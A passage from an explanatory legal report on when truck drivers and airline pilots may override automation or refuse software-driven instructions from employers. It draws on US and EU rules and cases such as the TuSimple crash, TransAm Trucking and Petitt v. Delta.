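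Both texts rely on a safety case, a documented argument by the manufacturer that the system is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires the manufacturer to support that argument with simulation, track tests and road tests, and to keep monitoring the vehicles after selling them. Regulation 157 instead prescribes many details of one type of system. The safety case suits vehicles that may have nobody to receive a takeover request.

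New UN regulations normally take at least six months to enter into force, so Regulation 185 would not apply before the very end of 2026. Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the United States among the countries that led work on the global technical regulation. That regulation will not bind American truck makers unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking. Neither regulation gives someone in the cab of an American truck a new right to override the automation.

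### The TuSimple crash

On 6 April 2022, a truck belonging to TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks, was travelling on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona, with two operators on board. One was a safety driver, who had to take over if the system made a mistake. After the operators engaged the system, the truck suddenly turned left. According to the trucking website CDLLife, video from the cab shows the truck leaving a middle lane, crossing the far left lane and hitting the barrier.

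The safety driver took over the steering after the left front tyre and the panel behind it had touched the concrete. Heavy Duty Trucking, citing the company's account, reported that the contact scuffed the tyre and damaged a radar unit. Nobody was hurt.

The system had carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. At 65 mph, the truck would have travelled about 2.7 miles in that time. An internal company report seen by the Wall Street Journal said that someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it, and that the system should have erased the command, according to the text of the Journal's article in the AI Incident Database.

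TuSimple blamed human error, because the operators had skipped steps when they re-engaged the system. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University replied that the system had turned the wheel, and that blaming the whole accident on people was misleading. Jalopnik's *Autonomous Truck Developer Under Federal Investigation After Highway Crash Prompts Safety Issues* summarises the common safeguards that they said would have prevented the accident. The system could have ignored any command more than a few hundredths of a second old, and it could have refused to engage while it was not working properly. The researchers also suggested preventing such a sharp turn at highway speed.

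The researchers have the stronger argument. The operators seem to have made a mistake, but people skip start-up steps fairly often, and a manufacturer can plan for that. TuSimple's own report supports the researchers, since the company acknowledged in it that the old command should not have been there. Chief executive Xiaodi Hou called the event "an incident with a correctable flaw" and took responsibility for it, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*.

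According to The Truckers Report, TuSimple later said that FMCSA had cleared it and that regulators had imposed no penalties. This does not establish whether the operators or the software caused the crash.

The safety driver had the right and the duty to override the system, and the steering wheel worked. The truck still reached the barrier because a vehicle at 65 mph travels about 95 feet per second, and the driver needed time to notice the turn, understand it and react. Preventing this would have required a limit on what the system could do before the driver had time to respond, since a rule guaranteeing an override would not have helped.

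### Whether a carrier may lock a system on

A carrier may want to stop its drivers from switching off emergency braking or lane-keeping. It can usually lock the off switch where the law does not require one, but it should not remove the driver's ability to override the system while driving. No single rule in Europe or the United States covers every system, so the answer depends on the equipment:

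| System | May the carrier lock the off switch? | May the carrier remove the driver's override? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Europe: yes, in principle; United States: probably, if the system works properly | Europe: no; United States: no specific ban for heavy trucks, but very hard to justify |
| Intelligent speed assistance | EU: probably not, because the approved design must let the driver switch it off | EU: no |
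| Speed limiter | EU: the law already requires a fixed limit; United States: the carrier may set its own | Yes, because a limiter has no driver override |
| Level 2 assistance | Europe: not if the system has approval under Regulation 171 | Europe: no; United States: no specific ban, but very hard to justify |
| Level 3 system | Europe: not if the system has approval under Regulation 157 | Europe: no |

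In Europe, the truck's approved design is the main obstacle to removing the driver's override. The manufacturer gets approval for a truck whose driver can interrupt the emergency braking. A carrier that disables this override no longer operates the truck in its approved condition and may break national rules on modified vehicles. The Vienna Convention requires that the driver be able to override or switch off equipment outside the UN rules, so a carrier that locks the switch can still comply if the pedals and steering wheel override the system.

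American carriers have more freedom because they may set stricter requirements than the federal safety rules, and the 2023 proposal would have required them to keep emergency braking on. But if a carrier fitted a device that stopped drivers from using the accelerator to cancel false braking, FMCSA could apply the restriction on unsafe added equipment that Perlman and colleagues noted, or the ban on operating a truck in an unsafe condition.

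A lock that is lawful when the carrier installs it can also become unlawful. If a driver reports repeated false braking and the carrier, without investigating, sends the truck out with the system still locked on, it can no longer claim that the lock makes the truck safer. The carrier should repair the system, let the driver switch it off where the law allows, or take the truck out of service.

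## When a manager tells a truck driver to follow the software

US law protects a truck driver who refuses to break a safety rule or take a serious safety risk, but not one who merely disagrees with the software. No federal statute appears to deal specifically with pressure to defer to software, so the driver has to rely on general rules about pressure from managers.

A driver who refuses to cross an icy mountain pass is obeying 49 CFR 392.14, the bad-weather rule, and the carrier may not punish the refusal. If the driver refuses a dry road only because another route looks quicker, the carrier can fire the driver in most states unless a contract prevents it. This is true even if the driver is right about the other route, because a slower route can still be legal.

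Four federal rules limit what the carrier can do:

| Rule | What the company may not do | Where and when the driver complains | What the complaint can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 USC 31105 | Punish a driver for a protected refusal or a safety complaint | Labor Department, within 180 days | The job back, back pay and damages |
| 49 CFR 390.6 | Threaten or punish a driver to get a safety rule broken | FMCSA, within 90 days | A penalty for the company |
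| 49 CFR 390.36 | Use electronic log data in a way that leads a driver to break the fatigue or hours rules | FMCSA, within 90 days | A penalty for the carrier |
| 49 CFR 392.6 | Schedule a run that requires speeding | No procedure of its own; the driver uses one of the first two | Depends on which one the driver uses |

### The right to refuse

The strongest protection for truck drivers is 49 USC 31105, from the Surface Transportation Assistance Act of 1982. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates complaints under it. According to OSHA's copy of the law, *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)*, nobody may fire, discipline or discriminate against a driver for refusing to operate a vehicle on either of two grounds. Pilots have a separate whistleblower law.

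The first ground is that operating the vehicle "violates a regulation, standard, or order" of the United States on commercial vehicle safety, health or security. That wording requires an actual violation, so a driver who honestly misjudges the road could lose.

The second ground is a reasonable fear of serious injury to the driver or the public because of the vehicle's hazardous condition. The fear is reasonable only if a reasonable person in the driver's situation would see a real danger of an accident, injury or serious harm to health. The driver must also have asked the employer, without success, to correct the hazard.

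The second ground suits a truck with faulty automation, such as one that brakes hard at every overhead sign. A driver who objects to the software's route because of ice should rely on the first ground, since ice is a condition of the road, not the vehicle.

The statute also protects drivers who complain about safety violations, record their hours accurately or cooperate with a federal safety investigation. It covers independent contractors while they are driving. A driver cannot sign these rights away, even by promising in a contract always to follow the app's route. Drivers also keep any further rights under state law or a union agreement.

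A driver has 180 days from the punishment to complain to OSHA, which then has 60 days to investigate. If OSHA finds that the complaint probably has merit, it issues a preliminary order, and the carrier has to take the driver back even if the carrier objects and asks for a hearing. If the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 210 days, the driver can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

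A driver who wins is entitled to the old job, back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs, and may also receive up to $250,000 in punitive damages. The driver has to prove only that the protected refusal contributed to the punishment. The carrier can then win only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the driver even without the refusal. In a dispute about software, the carrier may well record the reason for a dismissal as "failure to follow routing instructions". If the driver refused those instructions because of ice, the recorded reason describes that same refusal.

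### TransAm and the frozen brakes

In January 2009 Alphonse Maddin was hauling a trailer through Illinois for TransAm Trucking in temperatures below zero Fahrenheit. Around 11 p.m. he pulled over on Interstate 88 because his fuel gauge was below empty and he could not find the station where TransAm required him to refuel. Calemine told the Senate, drawing on the Labor Department's record of the case, that TransAm had given Maddin the wrong directions and the station was off a different interstate. When Maddin tried to leave, the trailer's brakes had frozen.

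The Tenth Circuit's *TransAm Trucking, Inc. v. Administrative Review Board* (2016) gives the rest of the facts. Maddin reported the brakes at 11:17 p.m., and the company said it would send someone to repair them. He then found that the heater in his cab did not work, and fell asleep. His cousin woke him with a phone call at about 1:18 a.m. and thought he sounded confused and was slurring his words. Maddin's torso was numb and he could not feel his feet. He called the company again, and it told him to "hang in there".

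About half an hour later he unhitched the trailer and called his supervisor, who told him either to drag the trailer with its frozen brakes or to stay with it. Maddin instead drove off in the truck to look for help, and returned when the repair truck arrived, less than 15 minutes after he left. TransAm fired him within a week for abandoning his load.

OSHA dismissed Maddin's complaint, but an administrative law judge and then the Labor Department's review board found in his favour. TransAm asked the Tenth Circuit to overturn the board's decision. The company did not dispute that he reasonably feared serious injury if he stayed or dragged the trailer. It argued that he had not refused to operate his vehicle, because he had driven it away.

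Two of the three judges rejected this argument and accepted the board's view that "operate" covers driving and other ways of using a vehicle under the driver's control. On this reading, a driver who refuses to use the truck as the employer directs has refused to operate it, even if the driver then drives it somewhere. The majority gave the example of a driver who is told to keep hauling an overweight trailer but unloads part of the cargo before completing the trip.

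Neil Gorsuch, who joined the Supreme Court the next year, dissented. He thought TransAm had given Maddin the option the statute requires, which was to sit still and wait, and that Maddin lost his protection when he instead operated the truck in a way his employer had forbidden. Gorsuch compared him to an office worker who may refuse to use a computer but may not use it to write a novel. He said the company's decision might have been unwise or unkind, but that Congress had not made it illegal.

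Fordham Law News' *Neil Gorsuch and the “Frozen Trucker”* republished a critique by the law professor Jed Shugerman, who called Gorsuch's dissent an abuse of statutory interpretation. That seems too harsh, since "refuse to operate" most naturally describes someone who won't drive. But the dissent fits Maddin's situation poorly, because waiting was one of the two things his supervisor had told him to do with the truck, and the one more likely to injure him.

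### Switching off the automation and driving on

The two readings lead to different results for a driver who turns off an automated system and keeps driving. Suppose a carrier requires its drivers to leave lane-keeping on, but on one truck the system keeps pulling towards the shoulder. The driver reports this and asks to drive without it, but the dispatcher says the system is fine and must stay on. The driver switches it off and delivers the load, and the carrier fires the driver for disobeying.

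On the majority's reading, the driver has refused to operate the truck in the manner directed. The driver had asked for a correction and not got one, so the statute would protect that refusal if the pull towards the shoulder was a real danger. On Gorsuch's reading, the driver has operated the truck in a way the employer forbade, so this part of the statute does not protect the driver, though it would have protected parking the truck.

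Gorsuch's reading would therefore push drivers towards the more disruptive choice. A driver who could have delivered the load safely by driving manually would have to leave it at the roadside. This is a reason to prefer the majority's result, though Gorsuch would answer that only Congress can fix the problem.

In an emergency, such as when lane-keeping steers the truck towards a car and the driver pulls the wheel back, the driver has no time to ask the employer for a correction, as the second ground requires. The driver would do better to rely on the first ground, because drifting into an occupied lane breaks traffic laws that the federal rules require drivers to obey. Neither ground protects a driver who turns the system off only because its warnings are annoying.

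How far a driver can rely on the majority opinion depends on where the case arises. The Tenth Circuit first issued *TransAm Trucking v. Administrative Review Bd* (2016) as a non-binding order in July, then as a published opinion in August. The published opinion binds federal courts in Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming. Elsewhere it is only persuasive, and it is less persuasive than it was. The majority had deferred to the Labor Department's interpretation under the Chevron doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Earlier decisions based on Chevron still stand, but a court that has not yet decided what "operate" means would now have to do so independently. However, the majority said it would have reached the same result from a dictionary.

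A driver who has time should therefore stop somewhere safe, report the fault in writing and ask for permission to drive with the system off. If the carrier says no, staying parked counts as a refusal to operate under either reading of the law.

### Threats and the coercion rule

The retaliation statute applies once the carrier has punished the driver. The coercion rule, *Coercion prohibited* (49 CFR 390.6), also applies to threats. FMCSA adopted it in *Prohibiting Coercion of Commercial Motor Vehicle Drivers* (2015), and it took effect in January 2016. It covers shippers, receivers and brokers as well as carriers. A broker that demands an impossible arrival time through its tracking app can therefore break the rule even though it does not employ the driver.

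In its non-binding guidance for drivers, FMCSA's *FAQs* (2026), the agency divides coercion into three elements:

1. The company asks the driver to do something that would violate a safety rule.
2. The driver objects and says that the task cannot be done without a violation.
3. The company threatens the driver's job or work, openly or by implication, or punishes the driver for refusing.

The second element is easy to miss in an argument about software. A driver who says "The road is iced over and I would be breaking the bad-weather rule" has made an objection that counts under the coercion rule, while "Your app is useless in winter" is only a complaint about a product. The driver can object by text, by email or in conversation.

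A threat is enough even if the company never carries it out and the driver never breaks the rule. The threat can be of dismissal, but FMCSA also lists fewer loads or miles, lost bonuses, less desirable routes and damage to the driver's reputation.

Software can impose some of these penalties automatically. Suppose an app lowers a driver's score for every departure from its route, and the carrier gives the best loads to drivers with high scores. A driver who avoids an icy road may lose work even though nobody made a threat. FMCSA's guidance does not discuss this case. The carrier chose the scoring system and benefits from it, so it should not escape the rule just because the penalty was automatic. But the driver would have to show that the lost work was punishment for refusing, which is much easier after telling a manager about the ice and asking for the score to be corrected. If the manager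 leaves the penalty in place, the carrier would struggle to argue that it was unintended.

The driver must put the complaint in writing, sign it and get it to FMCSA within 90 days. It must state the facts and, under the Code of Federal Regulations, identify the regulation that the company wanted the driver to break. FMCSA can penalise the company but cannot give the driver the job back. The driver needs the retaliation statute for that, so FMCSA's *Ill or fatigued operator* (2020) directs drivers to OSHA if they have suffered for a refusal.

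The two complaints are separate, so FMCSA may not have a complaint from a driver who has only spoken to OSHA. OSHA (2017) agreed with FMCSA to tell drivers who report safety retaliation, coercion or harassment that they should also file with FMCSA.

### Schedules that require speeding

The scheduling rule, 49 CFR 392.6, is the easiest of the four to apply to software, because a driver can check a schedule with arithmetic. If the software allows five hours for 330 miles and the speed limit is 65 mph throughout, the schedule is unlawful because the truck would have to average 66 mph.

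Most disputes will be less clear. A schedule of five and a half hours for the same trip requires an average of 60 mph, which is possible on an empty road but not with a fuel stop and a city to cross. The driver should write down the distance, the limits and the stops, and ask the dispatcher for a later arrival time. If the dispatcher refuses and threatens to take the load away, the driver can file a coercion complaint. FMCSA lists schedules that require speeding as an example of coercion.

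### Electronic logs and harassment

Most truck drivers have to record their working hours with an electronic logging device connected to the engine. The device shows dispatchers how much driving time a driver has left, which can lead them to demand that the driver use all of it. The courts made the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) deal with this problem.

In 2010 the agency issued a rule for carriers that had complied poorly with the limits on drivers' hours. If a single review found violations in more than 10 per cent of the records checked, the carrier would have to use electronic recorders in its whole fleet for two years. Three drivers and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), a trade group, challenged the rule in the Seventh Circuit. Congress had required any such rule to ensure that carriers did not use the devices to harass drivers, although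 carriers could use them to monitor productivity.

Judge Wood (2011), in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, found that the agency had dealt with harassment in one sentence, stating only that it had taken the requirement into account. It had not explained what distinguishes harassment from monitoring productivity. Its lawyer told the court that the devices would only monitor productivity, but the agency had written in the rule that they were for safety, not productivity. The agency had also failed to answer comments that carriers were using live data to press tired drivers to keep going. The court struck down the whole rule, and the U.S. Department of Transportation formally rescinded it.

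In 2012 Congress ordered the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to require electronic logging devices in most trucks whose drivers must keep hours records. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) did so and also banned carriers from harassing drivers. The ban, now 49 CFR 390.36 (*Harassment of drivers prohibited*), defines harassment as a carrier's use of information from the device when it knew, or should have known, that this would result in the driver breaking the hours rules or 49 CFR 392.3, which prohibits driving while ill or fatigued.

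J. J. Keller's *Coercion and harassment*, a guide from a compliance company, gives the example of a dispatcher who sees that a driver has stopped from fatigue with 30 minutes of driving time left. The driver's log correctly shows the time left, but it can't show how tired the driver is. If the dispatcher forces the driver to use the 30 minutes, the driver can report it as harassment.

OOIDA returned to the Seventh Circuit, arguing that this definition was too narrow. Judge Hamilton upheld the rule in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016). The agency had held listening sessions, surveyed drivers and carriers, and acted on some of what they said. For example, the devices must have a mute function or volume control because drivers feared that carriers would use the devices to interrupt their sleep. The devices must also keep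 the original record when someone edits it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Department of Transportation* (2017).

OOIDA's only example of harassment outside the definition was a carrier pressing a driver to continue in dangerous weather. Hamilton replied that the definition did cover this, because 392.3 applies when a driver's ability is impaired by fatigue, illness "or any other cause". This reading is generous, because ice affects the tyres more than the driver's ability or alertness. The bad-weather rule fits much better, but the harassment definition does not mention it, so a driver who wants to complain under 390.36 about pressure to drive on ice will need Hamilton's interpretation.

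The harassment rule covers technology other than the logging device only if the carrier uses the two together and they are "not separable". It would not cover a separate navigation unit. Many carriers run logs, messages and routes on one tablet, and it is uncertain whether the rule would cover a routing app on that tablet.

The second limit is that the driver must have broken the hours or fatigue rule. FMCSA's *What are the differences between harassment and coercion?* (2017) explains that harassment requires no punishment, because the driver did what the carrier wanted. A driver who refused therefore has a coercion complaint if there was a threat, but not a harassment complaint, while a driver who gave in may have both. FMCSA's *What information must be submitted in a harassment complaint?* (2019) requires the driver to explain how the device contributed, so the driver must admit in writing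 to driving when it was unlawful. Some drivers will reasonably want legal advice before filing.

### Pressure and software under EU law

European Union law puts more of the duty on the company. Article 10 of Regulation 561/2006, the EU's rules on driving time and rest, prohibits pay linked to distance, delivery speed or the amount of goods carried if it endangers road safety or encourages drivers to break those rules. The company must organise work so that drivers can comply, and it is liable for their violations, even those committed in another country. National law may let it show that it was not responsible. Customers and freight forwarders must make sure that the schedules they agree on comply with these rules.

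If an app pays a bonus for every early delivery and drivers skip their breaks to earn it, the bonus can be unlawful under Article 10 even if no driver has objected and no manager has made a threat. The American coercion rule would apply only if a driver had objected and the company had threatened or punished that driver.

Article 10 gives drivers no way to get back a job they lost for refusing an instruction. Reinstatement depends mainly on national employment law. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires member states to protect workers who leave a dangerous area when the danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable. A driver who stops on sheet ice has a good argument under that test, unlike one who refuses a schedule that is merely tiring.

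The EU's AI Act treats some workplace software as high-risk, including systems that allocate tasks based on a worker's behaviour or personal characteristics and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. This probably covers an app that gives the best loads to drivers who follow its routes, but probably not one that only finds the fastest road for a truck.

Under the EU's AI Act, an employer that uses a high-risk system must tell its workers that it is doing so and assign trained people to oversee the system, with the authority to disregard or reverse its output. These people will usually work in the office, and the Act does not let a driver overrule a manager who decides to follow the software. But the manager cannot use the excuse that nobody can change the system's decision. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

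The Platform Work Directive comes closer to addressing the problem. It prohibits digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making in ways that put undue pressure on their workers or endanger their health. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. The people who oversee the software must have the power to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

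The directive applies to platforms, meaning companies that organise individual people's work through an app or website at a customer's request. A driver who gets single delivery jobs from an app may benefit from it, but an ordinary carrier that employs its drivers and plans their routes with software is probably not a platform. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Drivers have to rely on that national law because a directive alone does not normally create duties for private companies.

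### An icy road on 4 January 2027

On 4 January 2027, routing software sends a driver off Interstate 80 in Wyoming and onto a state road to avoid a delay. The road is covered in ice, and the trailer slides once. The driver pulls into a turnout and calls the manager, who replies that the software shows the road as open and the load is due at noon.

The driver should then send a written message, even after objecting by phone:

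> I've stopped at the turnout at mile 12 because the road is covered in ice and the trailer has slid. Driving on now would violate 49 CFR 392.14, so I can't continue on this route. I can wait here until the road is treated, or go back to the interstate if you approve it and the road behind me is safe. Which do you want?

The message cites the bad-weather rule, the right one for ice, and leaves out whether the software is any good. It also offers two ways to deliver the load, so the carrier will find it harder to claim later that the driver did not want to work. A driver who is also exhausted should add 392.3. If the manager now wants the driver to speed to make up the lost time, the driver should add 392.6.

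If the manager tells the driver to wait, the driver should wait. Wyoming is in the Tenth Circuit, so a driver who went back to the interstate against orders could cite *TransAm*, but would have to argue about what "operate" means. That argument becomes worth making if waiting is itself dangerous, for example because the heater has failed.

The manager may instead say that next week's loads will go to someone who can drive in winter. This threat completes the three elements of coercion, whether or not the driver gives in. If the manager only repeats the instruction, that may not yet be coercion, but the carrier is still not allowed to punish the driver for refusing.

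The driver should keep:

- the messages and a screenshot of the route;
- photographs of the road, with the time and place;
- the weather report and any official notice about the road;
- a copy of the electronic log for that day;
- an account of the phone call, written the same day. FMCSA suggests that drivers email such notes to themselves to show when they wrote them.

Drivers should keep copies outside the company's systems, because a carrier will usually cut off a fired driver's access to its tablet and email.

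The driver files the coercion complaint with FMCSA through its National Consumer Complaint Database, which now works on mobile phones, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026). The driver must file it by 4 April 2027, 90 days after the threat. The same deadline applies to a harassment complaint if the driver gave in because the manager pointed to the hours left on the log.

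A driver has 180 days from the punishment to file a retaliation complaint with OSHA. If the carrier suspends the driver on 4 January 2027, the last day to file is 3 July. If it waits until 15 January and fires the driver, the complaint about the dismissal is due by 14 July, but the complaint about the 4 January threat is still due by 4 April. Because 4 April is a Sunday and 3 July is a Saturday, the driver should file by the Friday before each date.

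## When an airline presses a pilot to follow the software

An airline may give its pilots fuel figures, routes, speeds and rosters from software and expect them to follow these in normal conditions. It cannot legally punish a pilot for reporting that one of them breaks a safety rule. A pilot who refuses to follow the software without making a report is less clearly protected than a truck driver, because the US whistleblower law for aviation covers reports and does not mention refusals.

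### How the pressure reaches the cockpit

Planning software calculates the fuel for a trip, then adds the legal reserve and an allowance for delays and detours. Many airlines base this allowance on past flights over the same route. If the allowance would have covered 95 per cent of those flights, one in 20 needed more, and the captain may have reason to think that today's flight will too. Without extra fuel, the flight would still have its reserve, but the crew would have less time to wait for a storm to pass.

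Airlines care about small amounts of extra fuel because an aircraft burns more fuel to carry them. As a rule of thumb, a jet burns about 3 per cent of any extra fuel per hour of flight, or roughly a quarter on an eight-hour crossing. Higher fuel prices have recently made this more important. United's fuel costs rose 61.6 per cent to $4.84 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Aero Crew News' *United Lowers Outlook as Fuel Costs Jump 61%* (2026), although that doesn't mean United has pressed its captains to carry less fuel.

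Software also sets the speed. The flight management computer calculates the speed that minimizes the combined cost of fuel and time, using a ratio between the two costs, called the cost index, that the airline supplies. If a minute of flying costs the airline $30 and fuel costs 50 cents a pound, saving a minute is worth up to 60 pounds of fuel. If the price of fuel doubles, saving a minute is worth only 30 pounds, and the computer selects a slower speed. This basic calculation does not account for turbulence or how close the route passes to a storm.

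Rostering software checks a duty against the legal limits on hours, so it can correctly show the duty as legal when the pilot has hardly slept. EASA's *Fatigue Management* describes fatigue as often subtle and cumulative, and advises that managing it takes more than making sure staff report fit for duty.

Other pressure builds up over many flights. Airlines analyse recorded flight data to find problems such as approaches that are too fast, which helps safety. But a pilot who expects a call after every unusual approach may leave the autopilot on to avoid one, and a company policy of keeping the automation engaged adds to the pressure.

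The European Cockpit Association (ECA), a federation of pilots' unions, warned in *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* that airlines' economic incentives can put "subtle or open pressures" on pilots. It gave no figures for how often this happens.

### Telling a procedure from an instruction

A legitimate operating procedure applies to every crew, is set before the flight, and lets the captain deviate from it for safety and explain afterwards. A manager displaces the captain's judgement by imposing the software's answer on a particular flight and refusing to consider the captain's reason for rejecting it.

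An airline can ask a captain why they added fuel without applying improper pressure, because the dispatcher shares responsibility for the plan. It is therefore fair to require captains to use the planned fuel and record their reason for adding any. Forbidding them to exceed the planned fuel is unfair because it removes their share of that responsibility.

| Software or policy | Ordinary procedure | Instruction that displaces the captain's judgement |
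|---|---|---|
| Fuel figure | The captain may add fuel and gives a reason | The captain may not add fuel, or faces a test for doing so |
| Route and speed | Fly the planned route and cost index in normal conditions | Keep to them through severe turbulence or beside a storm |
| Roster | Planners use the software to reject illegal duties | A manager answers a fatigue report with "the system shows you as legal" |
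| Flight data | Safety staff study trends and speak to crews in confidence | A manager uses the data to discipline a captain for a reasonable safety decision |
| Automation policy | Keep the autopilot on where precise height-keeping matters | Keep it on even when it is flying the aircraft badly |

### Reports and refusals under US law

Under 49 USC 42121, part of a 2000 law known as AIR21, an airline may not fire or otherwise discriminate against an employee for giving, or being about to give, the airline or the federal government information about an actual or alleged violation of an aviation safety rule. The employee must reasonably believe there was a violation but doesn't have to prove one. In this respect, a pilot's report is better protected than a truck driver's refusal to drive based on a safety rule, which is protected only if there is an actual violation.

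A pilot has 90 days from the punishment to complain to OSHA, half the time a truck driver has. As in a truck driver's case, the pilot wins if the report contributed to the punishment, unless the airline proves it would have punished the pilot anyway. The remedies are also the same, except that the pilots' statute does not provide for punitive damages. That statute also does not protect employees who deliberately break a safety rule without the airline's direction.

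A refusal to fly can count as protected activity if it alerts the airline to a safety problem. The Employment Law Group, a law firm, describes the case of Luder, a Continental pilot whom the airline suspended after he refused to fly a possibly damaged aircraft that nobody had inspected. In 2012 the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board held that the law protected his actions. A judge later found that the retaliation had caused a psychiatric condition that kept him from returning to work.

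A pilot who refuses a flight should give the reason. "I won't take this aircraft until someone inspects it for damage" gives the airline information about a possible violation, while "Find someone else" does not. A dispute over extra fuel is harder, since a flight with the legal minimum may break no rule. The captain should connect the objection to a rule, such as the duty in 14 CFR 121.647 to consider weather and expected traffic delays.

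Fatigue is the clearest case. Under 14 CFR 117.5, a pilot who is too tired to fly safely may not accept a duty, and the airline may not assign it. If a pilot reports being too tired to continue, the airline may not let them. Each pilot must also state that they are fit before the flight begins. A pilot who is too tired must refuse a duty even if it is within every limit on hours in the rostering software.

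Section 117.5 is stronger than the truckers' fatigue rule, which doesn't make the driver's report conclusive. But section 117.5 does not itself forbid the airline to discipline the pilot afterwards, so the pilot would need AIR21 or a union contract for protection. The section applies only to passenger flights, unless a cargo airline has chosen to follow it.

### Voluntary reports and flight data

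Many US airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which pilots report their own mistakes and other hazards. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report. If it accepts the report, the FAA takes no legal enforcement action, and the airline normally agrees not to use the report for discipline. Intentional violations do not qualify.

Pilots can also report to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot reports within 10 days, the FAA will generally not penalize an accidental violation, provided it involved no crime or accident and the pilot has no recent violations.

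These programmes protect people who admit mistakes, but they give much less help to a captain who made no mistake and is in trouble for rejecting a fuel figure. A report written at the time is still useful evidence. The reports are not completely confidential, however. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Priddle v. United Airlines, Inc* (2022), the review board declined to review early a judge's order that the airline produce ASAP reports for a whistleblower case. The board thought the confidentiality concerns were speculative, and a protective order limited the use of the reports to the case.

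14 CFR 13.401 stops the FAA from using flight data from an approved monitoring programme to punish pilots, except for crimes and deliberate acts. The rule doesn't bind the airline, so pilots usually rely on a union agreement that lets only one or two trusted people connect the data to a name.

### Petitt v. Delta Air Lines

On 28 January 2016 Karlene Petitt, a first officer at Delta, gave two of its senior flight operations managers a 43-page report on the airline's safety culture. The report covered pilot fatigue, training, training records and the safety management programme, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020). eTurboNews' *Delta Airlines ordered to settle with whistleblower*, which relies heavily on her lawyer's account, adds that the report discussed senior pilots' inability to fly Delta's aircraft by hand.

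In March a Delta equal opportunity manager interviewed Petitt for about three hours, then contacted the airline's lawyers and spoke to a doctor. The doctor recommended a psychiatric examination before he had any contact with Petitt. On 22 March Delta removed her from service under a part of the pilots' contract that lets the airline check whether a pilot still meets the FAA's medical standards.

The doctor referred Petitt to an examiner who diagnosed bipolar disorder, which other doctors later ruled out, according to the Star Tribune's *Labor Dept. judge rules Delta retaliated against whistleblower pilot* (2020). The Mayo Clinic found her fit to fly, and a neutral examiner agreed. In August 2017 the FAA confirmed that she could keep her medical certificate. Delta returned her to flying status after 21 months, the National Law Review reports.

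Petitt complained to OSHA 76 days after her removal. OSHA took two years to investigate the complaint, then dismissed it, so she asked for a hearing. Delta conceded that the law protected her report. The main remaining dispute was whether the report had contributed to the referral.

In December 2020 Judge Scott Morris decided that it had. He also held that the referral was itself a punishment, because it put her career and livelihood at risk. He wrote that an airline may not "weaponize this process for the purposes of obtaining blind compliance by its pilots". He awarded her back pay, future pay and $500,000 in compensation, and ordered Delta to send the decision to its pilots.

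In March 2022, the review board upheld the finding of retaliation and the back pay, but set aside the future pay because of a legal error and the $500,000 award because the evidence did not support it. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Order Granting Complainant's Motion to Direct Respondent to Publish and Post* (2022), Morris gave Delta 30 days to publish his decision, even though the airline had taken the case to a federal appeals court. He approved a settlement that October, which Flying reported was "believed to be" $500,000.

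An airline needs the power to ground a pilot who is unwell, and Delta referred Petitt after an interview that one of its managers had thought worth raising with a doctor. But Delta failed to prove that it would have referred her without the safety report. The same reasoning should apply to other measures short of dismissal, such as an unscheduled simulator test, if a safety report prompted them. However, Petitt had not refused a flight, and her case took more than six years.

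### The European rules

Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots to report certain serious events within 72 hours and lets them report other hazards voluntarily. Their employer may not penalise them because of what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or where they seriously disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional responsibility. Each airline must consult its staff representatives and adopt internal rules for applying these principles, and each country must name a body to which staff can complain. The UK has kept the regulation.

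Like AIR21, the regulation protects a commander's report more clearly than the decision the report describes. If a commander reports a dangerously low fuel figure, the airline may not punish the commander for what the report contains. But if the airline already knew from its own fuel records that the commander had added 3,000 pounds, it could argue that it was acting on those records. The commander might then have to rely on national employment law.

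European law is more specific about long duty days. Under ORO.FTL.205, if something unforeseen happens after the crew have reported for work, the commander may use "commander's discretion" to extend the maximum duty by up to two hours, or three with additional pilots. The commander must first ask the other crew members how alert they are, and must send the airline a report afterwards. If the extension was longer than an hour, the airline must send a copy of the report to the regulator within 28 days.

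Suppose the limit is 12 hours and a delay would keep the crew on duty for 13 hours and 15 minutes. Rostering software may show the flight as legal "with discretion", but it is legal only if the commander agrees to the extension. The commander can extend the limit by up to two hours, but the airline has no right to that time. If the commander refuses, the airline has to find another crew, delay the flight or cancel it. The rule also requires a non-punitive process for the use of discretion, which would make little sense if the airline could punish a commander for refusing.

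Under the US rule on extensions, 14 CFR 117.19, the captain and the airline may together decide before takeoff to extend a duty by up to two hours, so an American captain can also refuse. Some smaller European operations still come under older rules. In February 2026 EASA proposed new duty limits for air taxis, medical flights and single-pilot airline flights, according to its *Fatigue Risk Management*.

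### What European pilots reported in 2026

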